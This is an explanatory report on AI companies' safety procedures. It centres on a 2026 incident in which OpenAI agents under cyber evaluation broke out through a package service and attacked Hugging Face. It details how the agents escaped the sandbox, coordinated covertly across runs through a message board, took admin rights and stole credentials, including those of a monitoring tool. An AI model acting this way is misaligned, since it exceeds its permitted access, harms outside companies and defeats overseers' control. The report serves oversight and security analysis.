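# Safety management procedures at AI companies and how independent security experts judge them after incidents

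## What are safety management procedures at an AI company, and when is control adequate?

Safety management procedures are the rules, roles and technical controls an AI company uses to contain its models, monitor them, and decide when to stop them. Companies need them because the newest models can break into computer systems, and because developers run those models on their own networks before releasing them to customers. In July 2026, models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has published an account of what went wrong, and outsiders have tried to judge it. This is difficult because the company holds most of the evidence about whether its models were under control.

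### Agents and cyber evaluations

An agent is a model with tools and a task that takes many steps. The model writes a command, a computer runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command, until the task is done or time runs out. A chatbot's dangerous advice has to be carried out by a person, but an agent can take the dangerous action itself.

A cyber evaluation tests how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI uses one called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks that require the agent to produce a working exploit. The test runs in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems and the internet.

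Developers restrain the models that customers use by training them to refuse harmful requests, adding classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous requests or answers), and giving them standing instructions to stay within bounds. They remove many of these restraints for a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main public document on severe risks, gives the reasoning. Testers want to know what a capable attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that almost never refuses, the strongest settings, and the best supporting software they have. If the model refused half the tasks, its score would reflect both refusals and lack of skill, and an attacker who got around the refusals would have a more dangerous model than the score indicated. OpenAI treats even the unrestrained result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

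That seems right as an argument about measurement, but it makes safety depend heavily on the sandbox. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026) gives a rough idea of how heavily. After the incident, OpenAI researchers measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its assigned task during ExploitGym. With the software and standing instructions that customers get, the rate could fall to less than one percent of the rate under the thinner instructions that researchers use. The company ran these experiments itself, they were preliminary, and "could fall" describes a good case.

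A company can remove a model's refusals for a test and still monitor it, though, because a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm does not change the test score. Yet Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had acknowledged running them without the safety monitoring of its public versions when they broke into three companies during tests. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters at the same briefing she covered that for models inside the laboratories "internal safeguards have not been deployed", though he did not tie this to a particular incident. When a company says it switched safeguards off on purpose, it is worth asking which ones, because the purpose of the test accounts for missing refusals but much less easily for a missing monitor.

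### The published framework and the people who apply it

A safety framework is a document in which a company names the dangers it tracks, the level of capability at which each becomes serious, and what it will do at that level. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It counts as Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) against many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

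At the High capability level, OpenAI commits to safeguards before release and security controls during development. At the Critical level, it also commits to safeguards during development and to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient.

The framework is meant for very large harms, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A break-in at one company falls far below that, so the framework alone probably doesn't settle how OpenAI should have run a test. Its central promise, to "sufficiently minimize" risk, is also vague. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, and that the document therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

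Events in August 2026 partly support his view. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept many Astra workloads on hold, while others continued under stricter security. The stricter security may have been the specification that the halt clause calls for, but OpenAI did not address this in the post, and an outside reader cannot tell from the clause. OpenAI also promised to revise its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) dated most of the existing text to 2023, although OpenAI had issued a reworked version in April 2025. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version among its posts from October 7 to November 9.

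OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group applies the framework. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards, and the group decides whether the safeguards are enough and makes a recommendation. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, and OpenAI notes in the framework that the group has no power to "filibuster".

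The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above them. OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee was formed in May 2024 and oversees major model releases. The committee can demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI calls this oversight independent. It is more independent than the advisory group, since the board does not answer to the chief executive, but board members still depend largely on what the company's managers tell them. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that the company also planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, who would also be advisers.

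These procedures apply mainly to deployment. The framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and models still in development if the company's forecasts justify it. But the advisory group may never review an experimental model that is halfway through a test. If someone has to decide outside working hours whether to stop that test, the decision falls to whoever is on call.

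### Containment, monitoring and incident response

Containment is everything that keeps a model within its permitted environment, including the sandbox and limits on network traffic, passwords and access to shared services. A sandbox could in principle have no connections, and each one is a possible way out, but agents need to install software and some tasks involve looking things up. OpenAI therefore let its test environments fetch software packages from an internal store instead of the public internet, and let some of them read web pages through a controlled relay.

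The usual remedy is defence in depth, which means using several independent controls for the same purpose so that if one fails, the others still achieve it. OpenAI listed it in 2025 among the practices it requires for High models. The controls need to be independent because controls that depend on the same thing can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, a second lock that opens with the same key as the first gives no extra protection against someone who has that key.

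Monitoring comes in two forms. Conventional security tools look for unusual network traffic or account use. Chain-of-thought monitoring automatically checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. Before July 2026, OpenAI did not use chain-of-thought monitoring on every run in which a model had tools. In August, it described a system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says this monitoring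 takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

Stopping a run is a separate problem from deciding to stop it, especially when thousands of jobs are running at once. OpenAI's post *Control Room* (November 2026) introduced a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) explained how it works. Every research job gets an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue before it produces more output. A job that involves agents also needs an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough. If Control Room breaks down, no job gets permission. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (2026) added that this last rule already applied to research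 on frontier models and would apply to the rest within days.

Most of the delay therefore comes from waiting for people to respond. The two half-hours and 35 seconds add up to about an hour from the first concern to the stop, if everyone responds on schedule. An automated monitor can also order a stop directly. All these figures are OpenAI's own.

Incident response means detecting, investigating, containing, fixing and reporting a problem. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, outlines the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. A warning can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether it counts as a safety incident, how severe it is, and whom to tell. Response teams look for the cause and the extent of the damage, contain it, and then work on longer-term fixes. A written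 retrospective is optional. OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and an agent that attacks a server during a test doesn't fit neatly under either plan. The company acknowledged this in August, when it announced a protocol for misbehaving models that would specify which behaviour requires escalation (passing the warning to people with authority to act on it) and who may order a halt.

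### When control is adequate

People who argue over whether control was "adequate" can easily mean different things by the word. The four questions below are a working division that doesn't come from any standard or company document. The example is a laboratory with something dangerous inside.

One test of adequate control is whether its design was fit for the threat known at the time. A design can fail this test even when each control works, as when a laboratory door has an excellent lock but opens onto an unlocked corridor that leads to the street. The test is limited to what was known at the time because hindsight makes gaps look obvious. OpenAI relied on this limit when it wrote that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". But in April 2025, fifteen months before the break-in, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had warned that models with strong cyber skills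 and the ability to act alone over long periods could bypass sandboxing or monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The dispute is therefore about whether OpenAI should have recognised that the models under test belonged to that class, which depends on what its staff knew about them by the summer of the break-in.

Did the controls work as designed? In this version of the example, the corridor door was supposed to lock too, but somebody wedged it open for a delivery and forgot to close it. Zero-days make this question harder to separate from whether the design was adequate. If the lock had a manufacturing fault that nobody knew about, then in one sense it failed to work as designed. But locks do have faults, and a designer who relied entirely on one lock made a mistake even if nobody could have predicted this particular fault.

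One test of adequate control is whether someone noticed the failure and stopped it in time. Staff may see an alert but mistake it for something harmless. Something like this happened at OpenAI about two weeks before the break-in, when a security alert led responders to a running cyber evaluation and on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. For outsiders, the natural measure of "in time" is whether the company acted before the agent reached anyone else's systems.

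One test of adequate control is whether the company corrected the causes of an incident and whether anyone checked the corrections. A company may leave a fix untested, or fix a fault in one system while the same fault remains in others. OpenAI has stated that its present chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity, and paged its security team, more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the monitoring's builders already knew the details of that incident, so this test is weaker evidence about how the monitoring would handle the next one, which will probably look different.

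Whether a company has had an incident does not by itself establish whether its control was adequate. A laboratory whose door is wedged open may lose nothing for years, and one where a guard catches an intruder in the corridor may be fairly well run.

### Who judges from outside

Outside review is any assessment by people who do not work for the company, regardless of who chose or paid them. Some reviewers can see much more than others.

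Most experts whom journalists quote have only public documents. Stein-Perlman was reading a published framework, and Chan was drawing on what companies had disclosed. Such experts can say a good deal about design, since a weak plan is often visible on paper. They also have no client who can stop them from publishing. But they cannot look at logs or find out whether a control was switched on.

Forensic firms that a company hires after an incident can examine system records directly if the client lets them, so they are well placed to establish whether controls worked and when anyone noticed the problem. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings. CrowdStrike also worked with OpenAI's outside lawyers, and the technical report lists it among the experts "retained to assist counsel". Such a firm ordinarily reports to the client and its lawyers, and the client decides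 what to publish. OpenAI also engages auditors to certify its security against formal standards, but they come on a schedule rather than in response to an incident.

Non-profit investigators work on terms agreed with the company. METR, which measures what advanced models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted models under control, reviewed the Hugging Face incident on such terms and published their own report. They saw material that no outside commentator had seen. But they were reviewing the models' behaviour, and a review with that scope can leave the quality of the company's security largely unexamined. The agreement is the first thing to read in such cases, to find out what the investigators asked for, what they got, and who could remove passages before publication.

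The law can entitle public authorities to information that a company would prefer to keep private. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act, and in it the company commits to reporting certain incidents to the authorities within legal deadlines. Under OpenAI's plan, its own staff first analyse whether an incident is reportable, so the company makes the first judgement about whether there is anything to investigate, unless an authority learns of the incident some other way.

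## What did OpenAI's procedures do at each step of the Hugging Face incident?

OpenAI's fullest account of the incident is its technical report of August 26, 2026. The report ends with a table of events, timed to the minute, that lets readers compare what the agents did with what the company's controls and staff did. Hugging Face investigated using its own records, and the two companies' accounts mostly agree where they describe the same events. But almost everything known about what happened inside OpenAI from April to July comes only from OpenAI.

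### The test environment

OpenAI ran each training or test job in its own container, a closed-off environment with a command line, a browser and a way to install software. Separate controls, with settings that varied by job, determined what each container could reach on the network. The containers for ExploitGym had no direct internet connection.

Agents installed software from an internal store, JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted on its own research network. Artifactory fetched packages from public sources and kept copies, so it had the outside connection that the containers lacked. Many jobs logged in to it with a shared credential that let agents store files as well as fetch them. An agent in one container could therefore leave files that an agent in another container would find. In its public statement of July 21, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated", which was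 true only of direct connections.

Some security monitoring covered the research network. OpenAI also monitored models' chains of thought, but mainly when employees used coding agents and much less in research jobs. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* described the system that runs models under evaluation as unmonitored by default, but it must have had some monitoring, because a security tool raised an alert about an evaluation in June.

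### April 20 to May 26: the first misuse and the first sighting

The earliest trace OpenAI later found dates from April 20, when an agent stored a stray file in Artifactory. On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent failed to reach the internet through Artifactory but managed to store a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a file it needed for its task and left a note in Artifactory requesting a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. They used the shared credential to do this and didn't have to break into anything.

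On May 26, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory and reached the internet. OpenAI staff first noticed a problem around the same time, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of unauthorised internet access. In unrelated research that day, other agents got online through OpenAI's controlled relay for web pages. These agents found six access keys that Hugging Face users had left in public view and used some of them to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July break-in.

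OpenAI doesn't say in its report who was on the internal team, what they concluded or whom they told. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company "knew as far back as late May". The team knew then, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the message board on July 5 and 6. Either nobody passed the May observation to them, or it reached them in a form that didn't convey what it meant.

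*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August, reports that on June 11 OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model with access to Artifactory and to the messages earlier agents had left there. This appears to be the research model that drove most of the July attack. The missed warning therefore looks more serious, because leaving the gap open gave the model a chance to practise. OpenAI's report confirms that the model trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open, and that training sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task.

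### June 27: the alert and the advice not to stop

On the evening of June 26 (all times are UTC), agents in an ExploitGym run used a zero-day in Artifactory to gain administrator rights over it, then created their own administrator accounts. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network.

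Detection was quick, and the diagnosis was correct but incomplete. The responders do not seem to have found the administrator takeover, which OpenAI discovered only on July 5. On-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One plausible explanation is that scanning a network looks like normal behavior in a test of hacking ability. But the responders knew that the activity had spread beyond the assigned targets and that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages. OpenAI had no protocol yet for misbehaving models, so the people on call had to use their own judgment.

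According to the event table, the extra time let the agents run their own commands inside Artifactory. They first did so on June 29, two days after the alert, and kept that ability until the service failed on July 4.

It's less clear that stopping the run would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. In July the agents got out through a different flaw, after OpenAI had shut down and rebuilt Artifactory. A halt on June 27 followed only by a quick repair might have failed in the same way. The halt would have helped more if OpenAI had also searched Artifactory, where it could have found the administrator accounts and the messages. OpenAI says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

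### July 5 to 7: discovery, rebuild and restart

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and crashed it. Monitoring systems raised an alert on July 5. Responders restoring the service found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised file stores and scripts that could run commands, and they recognised that someone or something had taken over Artifactory at administrator level. The agents had held administrator rights for nine days. OpenAI found out because the traffic crashed the service, so agents that generated less traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer.

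The responders took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 on July 6, less than six hours after the discovery time listed in the table. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the route that the agents had exploited and restricted the requests they could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Willison's chronology dates this whole response to July 4 and says OpenAI deleted the messages, whereas the technical report says it preserved the storage. OpenAI could have done both if the old storage went to investigators and the new service started empty.

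OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Its report does not name who approved the restart or describe any test of the rebuilt service beforehand. The repairs had some effect, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory failed on July 6. But at 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents were on the public internet again.

The restart is the hardest decision in the sequence to defend, given what OpenAI knew at the time. Before June 26, the company could argue that nobody had expected a model under test to find an unknown flaw in Artifactory, the service that stood between the sandboxes and the internet. By July 5, its own staff had established that agents had done so. OpenAI's defence that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat is therefore much stronger for the original design than for the restart. The rebuild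 closed the route the agents had used, but OpenAI put Artifactory back in the same position for the same kind of test.

The responders worked fast, and removing the shared credential fixed a real weakness. They seem to have treated the problem as a compromised server, and cleaning and hardening it was a reasonable response to that. But they missed that the agents had been cooperating across separate runs and could resume as soon as the tests did. Colleagues had found the message board on June 27, eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about it.

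### July 8 to 13: the break-in

On July 8 the agents set up a new message board in the rebuilt Artifactory. The next day an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that housed its sandbox, and later that night a second agent did the same. The second agent tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. It then got out through Artifactory, using another flaw.

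Also on July 9, agents broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. They later used the application as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. On July 10, one agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where agents in other runs could find them.

Early on July 11 an agent obtained internal credentials from one of Hugging Face's production servers, and that afternoon agents ran their first commands there. Within 13 hours they had gone from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). By July 13 they had copied private data and source code.

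Hugging Face's reconstruction starts earlier. The extract skybrian reproduced in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* covers about 17,600 recovered actions from July 9 to July 13. For roughly two and a half days of that period, the activity was inside Hugging Face's systems. The two companies' dates are consistent if the first two days were preparation from outside, as they are in OpenAI's table.

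OpenAI's table lists no alert at OpenAI between July 5 and July 19. Hugging Face raised the alarm about the break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it uses language models to sort security signals, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. Its staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected servers and began replacing credentials. The disclosure doesn't give the hour of detection. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which may mean its response that weekend was slower than it wanted.

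### July 16 to 21: from disclosure to admission

Hugging Face made the intrusion public on July 16. It had reported it to law enforcement and did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. Agents had taken Artifactory over for a second time on July 13, and on July 19 agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights. The table shows how the day went after the alert:

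- At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets (passwords, keys and the like), including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool itself.
- At 15:59, they gained full control of the machine on which Artifactory was running.
- By 16:35, they had administrator powers over a cluster in OpenAI's cloud.
- At 17:37, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

Responders took five and a half hours after the alert to make the first stop, and the worst damage to OpenAI's own systems happened during that time. The procedure OpenAI announced in August is supposed to take about an hour. July 19 was a Sunday, the June 27 alert came on a Saturday, and the July 5 alert came on the Sunday of a holiday weekend. Weekend staffing may have played a part each time, though OpenAI doesn't mention it.

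OpenAI treats the compromise of its own infrastructure as separate from the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the internal breach came first. The dates support both descriptions, because agents took over Artifactory in June but reached OpenAI's cloud cluster only after that attack had ended.

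The link between OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face emerged on July 20, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account.

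OpenAI responded much more broadly this time than on July 5. It blocked ExploitGym from running at all, initially cut off all outbound network access from the research containers, and then removed Artifactory from that environment. It also deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on July 21 and stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. On July 29, eight days after the announcement, it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed in an earlier sweep.

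### Who noticed first

In the July 21 statement, just after describing how the models got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI itself had caught the break-in.

Reuters gave a different account, which CTech carried in *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI realised the agent was its own only after Hugging Face's post of July 16. They said that staff spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19, and that the two companies did not discuss the matter until about July 20. An OpenAI spokeswoman alleged "several inaccuracies" but would not say what they were.

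The technical report, published a month later, confirmed most of what Reuters had reported. Reuters had been unable to establish why staff were looking at the logs. According to the report, they were responding to an alert the monitoring tool had raised on July 19. The two accounts still differ on what led OpenAI to discover its role. Two of Reuters' sources said the turning point was Hugging Face's post, while in OpenAI's account the alert had no apparent connection with Hugging Face, and staff found the link through the stolen credentials. In both accounts, OpenAI learned of its role about a week after the attack ended, as Forlini (2026) also concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

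Hugging Face therefore noticed the break-in first, at least four days before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. OpenAI had already noticed its agents misbehaving in May and again in June, but did not foresee what this could lead to. The sentence in the July statement is accurate about the alert on OpenAI's own network but misleading about how the attack on Hugging Face was discovered.

### What the agents harmed

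At Hugging Face, by OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quoted Hugging Face's findings that the agents accessed the content of five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym, and that the only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and its published software was clean.

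On July 16, Hugging Face was still assessing the effect on customers. It added a technical reconstruction on July 27 and later corrected the stated length of the campaign and the description of the datasets, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

The intrusions outside Hugging Face were smaller. The agents controlled the Modal customer's container, though Modal reported that its own platform remained secure. In a July 28 update, OpenAI said its models had used exposed credentials during the incident to enter four accounts, each on a different outside service. The models used one account to relay traffic and stage files and another to store data, and they only read from the other two.

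OpenAI lost control of part of its own cloud infrastructure and the secrets stored there. The agents also set up connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says, based on its own investigation, that the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

The harm to customers was limited for such a deep break-in, but OpenAI can take little credit, because nothing it did between July 11 and July 13 restrained the agents. They held credentials that would have let them do far more, but they were looking for material related to their test.

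### How long each step took

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team sees unauthorised internet access (May 26) | OpenAI links its models to the break-in (July 20) | 55 days |
| On-call staff advise against stopping the run (June 27) | OpenAI links its models to the break-in (July 20) | 23 days |
| On-call staff advise against stopping the run (June 27) | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems (July 11) | 14 days |
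| Responders discover the administrator-level compromise (July 5) | Cyber evaluations restart (July 7) | 2 days |
| Cyber evaluations restart (July 7) | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems (July 11) | 4 days |
| The break-in ends (July 13) | OpenAI links its models to the break-in (July 20) | 7 days |
| A monitoring tool raises an alert (July 19, 12:03) | Responders begin stopping the runs (July 19, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |

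The 23 days are fairer evidence about OpenAI's procedures than the more striking 55 days. The 55 days run from the team's sighting of a few agents to the discovery of the attack. That sighting involved a flaw that played no part in the final escape, and the attack had not yet begun. The June alert concerned the same test and service as the attack, and the people who received it had the chance to recommend a halt.

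The 14 days between the alert and the break-in matter more than either for judging whether OpenAI acted in time, since that was how long it had to prevent harm to Hugging Face. It had only 12 days to prevent harm to the Modal customer. Even a perfect response on June 27 would have come too late for the Hugging Face users whose keys agents had used in May.

The two days between discovery and restart were the only interval that was too short. After July 20, by contrast, OpenAI kept ExploitGym switched off, and even lower-risk cyber tests could not resume automatically.

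## What did security experts say was wrong with the containment?

Within days of OpenAI's admission, security experts said that its agents had escaped because the company had left them a way out. The test containers had no direct internet connection, but they could reach the package service, Artifactory, which had one. OpenAI replied that the agents got through Artifactory by exploiting a zero-day, or previously unknown flaw. Both statements are accurate. The two sides disagree about how much a careful designer should have relied on Artifactory.

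### What the critics had to go on

Much of the early criticism appeared in a TechCrunch article of July 22, which Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026) recounts in Hungarian. Dan Guido, founder of the security research firm Trail of Bits, said containment failed while safety protections were off. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity specialist, called it a huge failure of control and reasoned that a model able to do what Hugging Face had documented could not have been fully isolated. Daniel Card, a consultant, thought OpenAI had put too little effort into the test environment and its controls.

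The fourth critic, a researcher named Boone, said the incident looked like human error and should never have happened. He would expect an isolated test environment to have no physical connection to the internet. Origo calls him Martin, but he is probably Maarten Boone, whom the security firm Zerocopter has profiled as one of its researchers.

According to Origo, most experts regarded software flaws as an ordinary risk and thought the real mistake was putting a third party's package service inside a supposedly closed environment. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) called the incident "a major security failure" that OpenAI had turned into an opportunity for publicity.

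These experts were relying on only a few public documents. On July 22, Willison (2026) counted three: the paper describing the ExploitGym test, Hugging Face's disclosure, and OpenAI's statement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*. The Stack's *OpenAI has tough questions to answer on Hugging Face attack* called the OpenAI statement "exceptionally detail-thin". OpenAI didn't answer TechCrunch's questions, including whether a person or an AI had set up the environment.

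The critics could not know how many flaws the agents had used or which other controls had held. But they knew about the connection to a package service because OpenAI had described it, and their main argument depends on little else.

### Did the agents need a live package service?

An agent that can't install the software it needs may fail a test for reasons unrelated to its skill. OpenAI explained in its technical report that it used an internal service to reduce containers' direct contact with the outside and make installation more reliable. That is a sensible way to run an ordinary research network.

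Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, accepted that agents need packages but disputed that they need a live service to get them. He told The Stack, in *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, that the arrangement was "entirely unnecessary". He proposed that the agent ask for a package and that a human operator or another agent outside the sandbox fetch it. The package would then go into a location that the agent can read from but can't write to. *Agent Sandboxing*, a post by OpenHands, which makes software for AI agents, recommended a simpler setup with no outbound network path and a private store holding copies of only the packages the agent needs.

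OpenAI disclosed in August that the agents had misused Artifactory, mainly by making it send requests to the internet for them and by leaving messages in it for one another. Keirstead's arrangement, a read-only store with no outside connection, would have prevented both, even if nobody had known about the flaws in advance.

It would have had drawbacks, however. Human operators could not keep up with requests from many containers. An agent doing the fetching would need its own protection, because it would have to read text written by the models under test, which might manipulate it. OpenHands' version avoids this problem, but someone has to work out beforehand which packages each task needs. That may be impractical for training on a constantly changing mix of tasks, but ExploitGym is a fixed set, so OpenAI could have drawn up the list once and reused it.

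It is also unclear whether ExploitGym needed package access. OpenAI wrote that some workloads needed packages or web browsing, and that it intended others to run without internet access or tools. It didn't explain why a test of hacking ability belonged with the workloads that had more access. The containers were part of a general research environment that also handled tasks such as the spreadsheet exercise that led to the first misuse in May. A design that suits spreadsheet exercises can be much too open for a model trying to produce working attacks.

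Keirstead also asked why OpenAI had not made outbound traffic impossible. He said that high-security tests normally use a hardware data diode, a device that lets data pass in one direction only. Boone's demand for no physical connection is nearly equivalent. Both are difficult to apply to an agent, because commands must travel from the model to the container and results must travel back. The diode would therefore have to go around the model and the container together, and OpenAI would have to set aside a separate group of the expensive computers that run its models. That may be justified when testing the models most capable of hacking, but it would require much more than changing how packages arrive.

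### How far does the zero-day excuse OpenAI?

OpenAI repeated its defence in an update on July 28. According to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that the environment had no direct internet access and that the model had to find an unknown flaw to get out. In August, OpenAI added in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox.

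This defence is partly convincing. Nobody can patch a flaw that the software's maker has not discovered, and an ordinary security test could easily miss it. Origo acknowledged that criticism is easier in hindsight. The technical report also casts doubt on Origo's suggestion that OpenAI had misconfigured the environment, because the connection to Artifactory was deliberate. The main question is therefore whether the design was suitable for this kind of test.

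But the zero-days explain only part of what happened. The agents didn't need one to create their first message board. They used one flaw to reach the internet in May, another to become administrators in June, and others in July. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) noted that the release notes for a repaired version of Artifactory list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Some of these may have played no part in the escape, since OpenAI also used its models to look for flaws afterwards. Even so, a service with that many undiscovered flaws was a poor basis for the isolation.

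The August disclosures also made the sandbox itself look worse than early coverage had. In July, The Stack concluded that the sandboxes' design was not the problem, drawing on a July 1 talk by Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Bhardwaj compared ways of running unvetted code. Ordinary containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so an agent that exploits the kernel may take over the host. He preferred microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. An agent that takes over its own microVM still has to break through the virtualisation software to reach the host.

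Yet two agents took over the virtual machines around their sandboxes on July 9. On July 20, OpenAI ordered all workloads in that research environment to use microVM sandboxes, which suggests that some had been running without them. Card's complaint about effort therefore seems partly right, because although OpenAI's engineers had thought hard about sandboxes, the company had apparently not used its preferred design everywhere.

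By August, OpenAI had moved close to the critics' position. It wrote in the technical report that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", and that each security objective needs several overlapping and independent controls. It presented this as a lesson about the speed and skill of AI agents, but added that the same holds for human attackers and that old principles, such as giving each user or program only the access it needs, were still as vital as ever. If the principle was already sound for human attackers, the zero-day is a weak excuse for a design that let one service undo the isolation. In its August post, OpenAI went further and said the incident "should never have occurred", which is almost what Boone had said a month earlier.

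### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

The zero-day defence would be stronger if OpenAI had no reason to expect its models to find a zero-day. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the models' ability to find one was unsurprising. It published this the day after the admission, so it also wrote with hindsight, but it relied on assessments made before the incident became public.

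Two of those assessments concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, the less capable of the two models involved in the attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network. It estimated that human experts would need several working days to carry out the same attacks. Irregular, which specialises in testing models' cyber skills, reported that Sol had discovered multiple zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in real products, including widely used software. Irregular's finding is especially relevant because the escape depended on finding new flaws in Artifactory, a real commercial product.

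OpenAI's own classification supported the same conclusion. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the company was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, the level for models that can find and exploit real flaws automatically.

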